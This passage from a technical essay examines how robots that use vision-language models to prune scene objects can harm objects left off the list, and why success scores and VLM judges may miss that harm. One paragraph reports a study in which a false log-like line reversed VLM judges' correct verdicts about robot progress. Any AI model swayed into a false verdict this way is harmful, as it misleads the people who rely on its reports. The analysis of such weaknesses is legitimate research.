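$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \phi\,\lambda = 0$$

where $\phi$ is the gap between two surfaces and $\lambda$ is the force between them. At least one of the two must be zero, since surfaces that are apart can't push on each other. C3+ solves a linear version of this problem at every control step. Nine objects form 36 pairs that might touch, while three objects form only three. A pruned object has no body in this model at all, so the controller plans as if the robot and anything it pushes could pass straight through it.

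For the VLA, pruning removes the object from the image, much as CGVD does.

Suppose GPT-4o leaves out a glass of water that stands near the arm's path. The omission has different consequences in the three systems:

| Software | What remains of the glass | Likely result | When GPT-4o chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A fixed obstacle | The arm goes around it, or the planner finds no plan | After 120 seconds, or when the planner finds no solution |
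| Contact controller | Nothing | The robot may push the target into it | After 250 control steps, or after an error code |
| VLA | Nothing in the edited image | The arm may hit it | Never |

Leaving the glass off the planner's list protects it, as the stay-put rule would. Listing it puts it at greater risk, because the planner may then have the robot pick it up and move it. If someone doesn't want the robot to touch an object, it should therefore be off the planner's list but on the VLA's. The planner's prompt instructs GPT-4o to reduce the clutter but doesn't explain that pruned objects remain as obstacles.

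With the contact controller, listing the glass lets the software predict a collision but doesn't necessarily prevent one. Only the target has a goal position, and the paper describes no penalty for moving anything else, so the controller could still plan a motion that pushes the glass aside.

Merging also works differently in the planner and the controller. The planner merges only objects that the robot can move together stably, and it moves the whole stack by its lowest object. It can't separate merged objects, and it counts only the lowest object's mass, so it would treat a light tray full of heavy blocks as easy to lift. The controller can merge a loose pile. It updates the pile's outline as the scene changes but doesn't predict how the pile will change shape when the robot pushes it.

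### Fetching blocks from a crowded table

Liao and colleagues tested the planner in three simulated scenes. In the simplest, 14 other blocks stood near the block the robot had to move. The second added more blocks behind it. In the third, two target blocks sat on a tray and another stood in clutter, with up to 29 distractors on the table.

Pruning made little difference in the simplest scene. In the other two, the planner often ran out of time when it kept all the objects, and pruning raised its success rate. The paper gives exact figures only for a simplified version of the prompt, with which pruning raised success from 20% to 52% when clutter blocked the target and from 32% to 58% with the tray. The planner still failed in more than 40% of episodes, and the paper doesn't separate failures where GPT-4o had fixed in place a block that needed to move from those where the search was too slow.

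A simpler rule that keeps only the objects closest to the target can leave out one the robot needs to move. In a scene from Liao and colleagues, the robot first has to move a block that isn't among the four nearest objects. GPT-4o kept that block, along with some objects the robot didn't need.

Researchers have also used language models to shorten a planner's list of objects in problems beyond tabletops. *Simplifying Robot Task Planning with Large Language Models*, a project from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this on problems with hundreds of objects in four planning domains. The model rewrites each problem without the objects it classifies as irrelevant.

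### Pushing a letter through other letters

The contact controller, C3+, had to push a block shaped like a letter to a given position and orientation among other letters. In simulation, C3+ failed in 5 of 18 trials when it considered all objects, but reached the target in every trial when VLM-Focus pruned the scene. With seven objects, C3+ alone took over 1,600 seconds on average, while C3+ with VLM-Focus took roughly 30 to 125 seconds with four to nine objects. Querying GPT-4o took less than two seconds.

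In a revised version of the paper, *LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026), the robot no longer had a perfect record. It succeeded in 39 of 45 trials with pruning and 17 of 30 without. Those totals don't cover the same scenes. At five trials for each number of objects, they imply nine scene sizes with pruning and six without, and the extra three were presumably the most crowded. Pruning probably does improve the success rate.

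Part of the speed comes from the prompt, which tells GPT-4o to choose fewer than four objects. This limit suits the controller, which becomes very slow with more objects. But in a scene with nine objects, GPT-4o has to leave out at least six, even if five of the nine matter.

Liao and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's selections with distance-based rules, which kept either the three objects nearest the goal or everything within a radius of 5 to 25 cm. GPT-4o's selections led to more successes over 30 trials. The researchers still call distance a reasonable heuristic, and attribute the difference to tasks where the robot must deal with something further away before it can finish.

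A real robot arm succeeded in 77% of trials with pruning and 87% with merging. The pruning trials required the letter to end up in the right position and orientation, while the merging trials required only a rough position, so the higher rate doesn't show that merging is better. The revision reports 80% for each.

Each hardware trial allowed up to three selections, and many succeeded only after the first selection had failed. Liao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o at first pruned objects whose contacts mattered, and that the feedback corrected this. That is plausible, but a retry also gives the controller more time and starts from wherever the previous attempt left the letter. The paper reports no hardware trials that retried with the same list, so it is unclear how much the new selections contributed.

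### Extra bowls and toy fruit

Liao and colleagues tested the VLA, π0.5, on simulated tasks in which the instruction identifies a bowl by its position, and added more bowls to the table. π0.5 succeeded in 85% of episodes without the extra bowls and 50% with them. When the software hid what GPT-4o had judged irrelevant, success rose to 70%. The simulator supplied exact outlines, so the detector's mistakes can't explain the remaining gap, which Liao and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's imperfect selections and the policy's sensitivity to unfamiliar scenes.

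In one example, GPT-4o kept a second bowl, which the paper attributes to ambiguity in the prompt. Because of this false inclusion, π0.5 may move the wrong bowl. But hiding one of the two could have left only the wrong bowl in view, so keeping both was probably the better choice for software that, unlike PLGA, can't ask the user.

On a real arm, π0.5 had to pick up a toy fruit and put it in a bowl. The project page gives separate rates for the two stages, in per cent of ten trials:

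| | Pineapple | Pear | Banana | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up, full image | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Picked up, filtered image | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Placed, full image | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placed, filtered image | 50 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

In total, the robot placed the fruit in 2 of 40 trials with the full image and 18 of 40 with the filtered one. It picked up the pear equally often with either image but placed it more often with the filtered one, so filtering helped with placing as well as picking up. Perhaps hiding the other bowls helped it find the right one. Ten trials per fruit are too few to conclude much more.

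The prompt for these trials strongly favours removing objects. GPT-4o must list every movable object as a distractor unless it is the target, part of the robot or something else the task requires. If GPT-4o is unsure about an object that the instruction doesn't mention, it must remove the object. In a kitchen, it would have to remove the glass of water beside the spoon even if it judged that the glass might matter.

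### The prompt that stopped merging

Liao and colleagues also ran VLM-Focus with a much shorter prompt to check whether the results depended on careful wording. They conclude that "results remain comparable to the original prompt". The figures for the VLA (69%) and for pruning in the controller (77%) support this conclusion, but the same table gives a success rate of 0.00 for merging in the controller, compared with 87% on hardware with the full prompt.

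The paper doesn't comment on the zero. A good explanation is that the short prompt requires objects in a group to be "stably movable together", which makes sense for a planner that lifts stacks. Letters lying side by side on a table don't meet that requirement, so GPT-4o may have merged none of them and left the controller with every letter as a separate object. The zero could also be a placeholder for a test that nobody ran.

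The revision supports this explanation. Its merging prompt tells GPT-4o to ignore the rule about shared bases and gives nine separate letters as an example of the worst possible answer. The robot succeeded in 80% of the hardware trials with that prompt. The revision also drops the claim that wording makes little difference. If the zero is real, a rule meant for one kind of software made the method useless in another, even though GPT-4o was following its instructions.

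### Which omissions trigger a new selection

VLM-Focus queries GPT-4o again only after a timeout or an error code, both of which mean that the robot hasn't finished. It can therefore correct an omission that stops the robot from finishing, but not one that lets the robot finish while harming another object, because that run triggers neither condition and counts as a success. This is an inference from the design, and Liao and colleagues didn't test it.

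Suppose the controller has to push a box to the middle of a table, and GPT-4o has pruned a full toolbox and a wine glass. If the box runs into the toolbox, it stops. After 250 control steps, the software reports to GPT-4o that its answer wasn't solvable, and GPT-4o can add the toolbox. If the box runs into the wine glass, it pushes the glass off the edge of the table. The box still reaches the middle, so GPT-4o gets no feedback that it should have listed the glass.

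The loop is better at detecting the omission of heavy objects than of light ones, because heavy objects are more likely to stop the robot. Detection doesn't depend on how much the user cares about the object.

Even when an omission blocks the task, the correction may come too late. The planner fails before the arm has moved, so a bad selection wastes about two minutes of computing. With the controller, the mistake shows up only after the robot has started pushing things, and a new list won't repair a broken glass. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper that "there remains the possibility that the pruned system leads to irrecoverable failures". They considered testing each selection in simulation before the robot moves, but this would take too much computation for some controllers. The revision keeps the point about simulation but omits the sentence about irrecoverable failures.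 In any case, that sentence covers only failures, and the loop would record the run with the wine glass as a success.

The feedback can also make the next selection worse. After a timeout, GPT-4o gets a message from the planner to choose a larger set of objects. This helps if the planner wasn't allowed to move a block that was in the way. But a planner can also time out because it has too many objects to consider, which is why Liao and colleagues introduced pruning. In that case, a larger set slows the search. It also lets the planner move more objects, so the robot might now be allowed to pick up a vase that was a fixed obstacle on the first attempt.

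The controller sends GPT-4o a vaguer message, which states only that its last selection wasn't solvable. Liao and colleagues say more explicit feedback, such as the cause of the failure, would be an improvement. Knowing the cause would help in the toolbox case but not in the wine glass case, where there is no failure to explain.

The experiments couldn't have revealed this problem, because success in them, too, depended only on the target objects. A harm test like the one Batra and colleagues proposed could supply the missing signal. A VLM that compares the scene before and after could also supply it, if it detected the damage.

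### Grading contact instead of removing objects

The original prompt asks GPT-4o for a third list, of light objects that the robot could push aside. The software doesn't use this list yet, but Liao and colleagues suggest it for future work, so that the planner could leave those objects out of its collision checks. The prompt excludes heavy objects, but the list could still include a wine glass because it is light. The planner could then ignore collisions with the glass, which pruning now protects.

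*IMPACT* (2025) also allows a robot to touch things while moving through clutter, but it has GPT-4o assign each object a contact cost. In one scene, a toy bear has a cost of 4, a glass bottle 9, and the salt shaker the robot has to reach −1. Software turns these costs into a three-dimensional map, and a motion planner searches it for a path with acceptable contacts. Both the bear and the bottle stay in the planner's scene, and the robot can brush against the bear when space is tight while keeping away from the bottle.

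These costs reflect what the user cares about better than weight does, and a person can check them before the arm moves. But GPT-4o still has to guess them. If it gave the bottle a cost of 2, the planner might choose a path that knocks the bottle over, and the arm would reach the salt shaker without any error.

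## Whether a wrong selection would be noticed

VLM-Focus chooses its objects again only after a timeout or an error code, so if the robot breaks a glass but still finishes its task, the system gets no signal that its list was wrong. A user in the room would see the broken glass, but developers who run thousands of trials rely mostly on a success score or on a second VLM that judges the recordings, and either can miss it.

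### What a success score leaves out

BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household chores, scores a robot by the final state of the objects in the task's goal. If the task is to put three appliances in a cabinet and close it, there are four conditions, and a robot that puts all three appliances in but leaves the cabinet open gets a "Q-score" of 0.75. The score doesn't depend on how the appliances got there or on what happened to anything else in the room.

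In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the VLA that won the benchmark's 2025 competition, ten for each of 50 tasks. They sorted the causes of failure into ten categories, including failed grasps, bad placement, confusing one object with another, doing steps in the wrong order and collisions. Failed grasps were the most common. Collisions were also frequent, and the robot almost always hit something it wasn't handling at the time, such as a table or container. The rooms were mostly uncluttered, so crowding doesn't explain this. The experts were looking for why parts of a task failed, so they may have left out collisions that didn't affect the task.

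The Q-score has no penalty for any of this contact. Rasouli and colleagues propose a replacement:

$$\text{seQ} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, p_i\, h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j}{N+M}$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if goal condition $i$ holds at the end, $p_i$ is 1 if the object stands upright where it should, and $h_i$ is 1 if the robot didn't drop or mishandle it. The second sum covers $M$ "support objects", such as a chopping board, which the robot uses but doesn't have to deliver. Each $s_j$ is 1 unless the robot drops the object, causes a similar hazard with it or shifts it by more than 10 cm. Contact alone doesn't lower the score, because a robot often has to touch or move things to reach its target. In one lunchbox trial, the robot met four of six goal conditions and dropped the chopping board. Its Q-score was 0.67 and its seQ was (4 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.625. If the board had stayed in place, the seQ would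 have been 0.75.

Rasouli and colleagues took the support objects only from the task's definition, to keep the computation manageable. A glass that isn't in the definition can fall off the table without changing seQ. The new score also rewards inaction. When the task was to cook cabbage, the winning VLA met none of the goal conditions but scored 0.389, all of it for support objects it hadn't disturbed.

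Another benchmark, *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), counts collisions with every object that isn't a target. It places obstacles in the space the arm has to sweep through and records both ordinary success and success without a collision. With 6 to 15 obstacles, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 61% of episodes but did so without a collision in only 48%, so about a fifth of its successes involved a collision. For π0 and X-VLA, the share was about 30%. These shares are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary table, because the obstacles were put in the arm's way on purpose.

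*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a written safety specification, and software checks the simulator's state against it at every step. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke the specification. Policies without fine-tuning looked safe in 78 to 83% of runs, mostly because they did little. In runs where they touched a task object, they broke the specification 30 to 54% of the time.

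| Score | Objects that count besides the target | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K's Q-score | None | Nothing |
| seQ, from Rasouli and colleagues | Support objects in the task's definition | A fall or similar hazard, or a shift of over 10 cm |
| Collision-free success in *RoboPRO* | All other objects, and fixed furniture | A shift of over 1 cm, a turn of over 0.1 radians, or sustained force of over 10 newtons on furniture |
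| Safe success in *ManiGuard* | Whatever the specification covers | Any breach of the specification |

If the robot slides a full glass 5 cm towards the edge of the table, only *RoboPRO*'s score is certain to record the movement, but it would also record an empty cardboard box sliding the same distance. To distinguish the two, someone has to decide which objects matter, which is the same decision the score was supposed to check.

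### How well VLMs judge robots

The simulator has the position of every object, but with a real robot, developers increasingly give a VLM the recording and the instruction and ask whether the robot succeeded. The answer may then serve as a training reward, a filter for training data or a signal to try again.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, trained such a judge on about 31,000 examples, half of them failures made by altering successful demonstrations. Before the robot moves, the judge checks a written plan against the instruction and an image of the scene. After each step, it compares images from before and after the step with the step's description.

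The judge caught 85% of wrong-object errors in execution and 63% of those in planning. The planning figure matters more here because naming the wrong object in a plan is a selection error, while picking up an object the plan didn't name is usually a grounding or control error. The judge also approved 92% of valid plans. At these rates, if it checked 1,000 plans, of which 100 named a wrong object and the rest were valid, it would catch 63 of the bad plans, miss 37 and reject 72 good ones.

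Even an imperfect judge can help. In real-robot trials, people moved objects during the task or swapped one for a wrong one. The robot succeeded in 9 of 60 such trials without a judge, 25 with an untrained VLM as the judge and 38 with Guardian. Both judges allowed up to three retries, but only Guardian sent back written reasoning to help with replanning, so better verdicts may not explain the whole difference. When Guardian didn't send that reasoning, the robot succeeded in 33 trials.

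None of Guardian's failure types involves an object that the plan doesn't mention, so none covers a robot that delivers the spoon but floods the table. The planning failures are a wrong object, a wrong destination or state, and steps that are missing, contradictory or in the wrong order. The execution failures are bad grasps, wrong objects, wrong placements and steps that made no progress. *RoboJev* (2026) describes another VLM judge, whose prompt has a similar list that doesn't cover the spoon example either. That list consists of a dropped object, incorrect placement, an unfinished attempt and the wrong task.

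Pacaud and colleagues tested several judges, but on data from few sources. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded with real robots. About three quarters of the failures were unintended. They asked 13 VLM judges only whether each attempt had succeeded, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures judged correctly. Guessing scores 0.50.

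The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Guardian scored 0.63, almost the same as the general-purpose model it was trained from. Guardian did well on data from its own developers and worse on other data. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts have properly connected, no judge scored above 0.60. After looking through recordings, Navasardyan and colleagues had the impression that judges mostly catch a robot handling the wrong object and mostly miss slipped grasps and bad releases. This fits Guardian's 85%. FailBench excludes planning failures, so it has no figure to compare with the 63%.

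Navasardyan and colleagues also report that judges treat ambiguous evidence as evidence of success. In one recording, a toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer. The judge's written reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but did not answer it, and the judge concluded that the robot had succeeded. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the judge reported that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

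The abstract calls this a systematic bias, which overstates the evidence. The claim rests on an informal reading of one model's reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it, and the paper acknowledges that nothing in that part is statistically supported. Guardian's execution results show a similar bias, with 24% of failures missed but only 9% of successes. However, two of FailBench's specialised judges answered "failure" to nearly everything. The VLM judge in *OSCAR* (2026) also leaned towards failure, wrongly passing 10% of 50 failed attempts and wrongly failing about a third of 50 successful ones. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the model and the prompt, so a developer would have to measure it for each judge.

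### When the judge misses what the selector missed

All these tests ask whether a judge can tell that the instructed task failed. An omission can do its damage while the task succeeds. Take the glass beside the spoon again, and suppose one VLM selects the objects and another judges the result:

1. The selector lists the spoon and the towel and leaves out the glass.
2. The robot puts the spoon on the towel and knocks the glass over.
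3. The judge receives the same list and checks those two objects. Both are where they should be.
4. The judge reports success.

The judge has made no mistake about the objects it checked, so a more accurate judge with the same list would give the same answer. A system could easily be built this way, because passing the list to the judge is a natural way to focus it on the task. Guardian's execution check already works from the planner's description of each step, though it also receives the overall instruction.

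Withholding the selector's list from the judge may not be enough to expose a wrong selection. A judge given only "put the spoon on the towel" has to work out what success requires, and it may well treat anything the instruction doesn't mention as irrelevant. If the selector did the same, the judge will arrive at the same list. A judge that treated unmentioned objects as relevant would catch the error. The checks that Chatterjee and colleagues built for goal images count any unmentioned object that has moved, so they would flag the glass, but also every unmentioned object that the robot had good reason to move.

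A judge can also miss an omitted object because the object has been removed from the images it receives. If it received CGVD's edited images, it would see painted tabletop where the glass had been. In a milder case from FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues had a model draw a box around the region that should show whether the attempt worked, then cropped the video to that box before judging it. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop helps because it removes things unrelated to the task, but it would also remove a fallen glass outside the box.

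Other selection errors can go unnoticed in the same way. If the goal is a photograph and the selector wrongly selects the newspaper, a judge that compares the final scene with the photograph will give the robot credit for moving it. If the selector picks a colleague's mug by mistake, a judge that checks for "the mug" will accept it.

How much a second model helps therefore depends on a conditional probability:

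$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{selector misses}) \times P(\text{judge misses} \mid \text{selector missed})$$

Suppose the selector leaves out the glass in 10% of the scenes where the robot would hit it. If the judge misses 10% of fallen glasses regardless of what the selector did, both miss the glass in 1% of those scenes. If the judge uses the selector's list, it misses every glass the selector left out, so both miss it in 10%.

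There seems to be no published experiment that gives a selector and a judge the same object list and counts the omissions that both miss. The closest, *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026), tested whether text from a robot's software can change a judge's verdict. It paired clips of a robot losing progress with one false line, written like a log entry, stating that the robot was advancing. With three VLM judges, this reversed correct verdicts 10 to 35 percentage points more often than a neutral line did. A warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the false line reversed 32 of 91 verdicts without the warning and 1 with it.

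So judges do rely on text from the robot's software, sometimes even when the images contradict it. A bad object list would probably be harder to guard against than a false progress report. A judge that follows the warning and checks the images can catch a false report, because the images contradict it. But if the list names only the spoon and the towel, it is consistent with the images, since both objects are there, and the images can't show whether the user also cares about the glass.

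*RoboPRO* would be a good place to run the missing experiment because its simulator records exactly which objects moved. Researchers could show the same recordings to three groups of judges, giving one the selector's list, giving another only the instruction, and asking the third to describe every change in the scene. They could then compare how many disturbed objects each group reports.

### Small error rates in scenes with several objects

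Even a low rate of omission adds up when several objects matter. Suppose a scene has five relevant objects and the selector misses each with probability 0.05, independently of the others. Then the probability that it misses at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^5 = 1 - 0.774 \approx 0.23$$

That is nearly one scene in four, even though the selector is right about each object 95% of the time. The 0.05 error rate is only an illustration, because none of these studies measures it.

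Independence is doubtful because omissions tend to have common causes. Dim light or a poor captioner can affect every object in a scene at once, and a selector that leaves out whatever the instruction doesn't mention will leave out the glass, the laptop and the candle together. If the five omissions always occurred together, 5% of scenes would have an omission, and all five objects would be missed in each. If no two ever occurred together, 25% of scenes would have an omission. Any other pattern of dependence gives a percentage between these two, but the average is always 0.25 missed objects per scene.

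The selector can also omit the same object day after day. An average omission rate of 5% might mean that every household has the problem one day in twenty, or that one household in twenty has it every day because the selector never counts its heirloom vase as relevant. Running the selector again would not help in the second case.

The assumption matters more when a judge is added. If the judge also overlooks each object with probability 0.05, independently of the selector, both miss a given object with probability 0.0025. They then both miss at least one of the same five objects in $1 - 0.9975^5$, or about 1.2%, of scenes. If the judge works from the selector's list, the figure is still 23%.

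FailBench gives some evidence that VLMs' errors are not independent. Excluding two judges that almost always answered "failure", the other eleven all gave the wrong verdict on the same 59 attempts. If their errors had been independent at their average rates, even one such attempt would have been unlikely. Part of the overlap arose because several judges leaned towards the same answer, and some recordings are probably hard for any model. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison. These errors concern whether a task succeeded, but there is little reason to expect two VLMs to disagree more about which objects a user cares about.

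### A robot that can decline to act

A robot could also detect its own uncertainty before it moves. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability*, Koh, Dinesh and colleagues (2026) built a system that fetches a described object but can defer, or decline to grasp anything. It can also move its camera or lift a cover to get a better view first.

A VLM answers questions about each candidate's colour, shape and markings, and whether it is inside or outside a container. The software combines the answers from several views into probabilities for each candidate in each position, for a target that is present but not yet found, and for no target. The robot may grasp only if exactly one candidate that fits the instruction has a probability of at least 0.063. This threshold comes from 20 calibration episodes, and in 19 of them the probability of the true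 answer never fell below it.

Among the permitted actions, the robot picks the one with the lowest cost. The cost of a grasp is

$$Q_{\text{grasp}} = 0.008 + (1 - b) + 0.5\,b\,(1 - p)$$

where $b$ is the probability that the candidate is the right one and $p$ is the probability that the grasp works, which Koh and colleagues set at 6/7. Deferring costs 0.8 times the probability that the target is present. If the software is 95% sure of a candidate and gives a 2% chance that the target is absent, grasping costs about 0.13 and deferring 0.78, so the robot grasps.

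In simulation, the robot succeeded in 19 of 25 episodes, where success meant fetching the right object or deferring when it was absent. The best competing method succeeded in 12. With so few episodes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (57 to 89% and 30 to 67%). The robot still succeeded in 19 episodes without the threshold rule, and two other simplified versions succeeded in 20 and 21, so the results don't show that the rule helps. Without the option to defer, the robot failed all five episodes with no target, because deferring was the only way to succeed in them.

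Koh and colleagues ran five trials on a real arm in each of six conditions. In five conditions, the robot succeeded in every trial. In the sixth, the software falsely reported that a camera movement had failed, and the robot deferred all five times even though the target was there. Koh and colleagues had inspected the calibration episodes during development, so they claim no statistical guarantee for the threshold.

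The probabilities in this system cover only which object is the target, whether it is in the container and whether it is there at all. Suppose the user asks for a cloth that has a full glass standing on it. Only one cloth is in view, so $b$ is close to 1 and grasping has a low cost. The glass doesn't change that cost. A separate check rules out grasps in which the arm would collide with something, but the arm could tip the glass over without touching it, just by lifting the cloth. With two identical cloths and nothing else on the table, the robot might defer, although either cloth would do and lifting it could cause no damage.

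A higher threshold wouldn't help, because the software's confidence about the cloth is justified. To defer because of the glass, it would need another estimate for each nearby object, combining how likely the action is to disturb it with how likely the user is to mind. PLGA asks the user about preferences of this kind, but only after a change in the user's behaviour has prompted it to look for one. Koh and colleagues' system reserves some probability for a target it hasn't found yet, but not for a visible object it hasn't recognised as something the user cares about.
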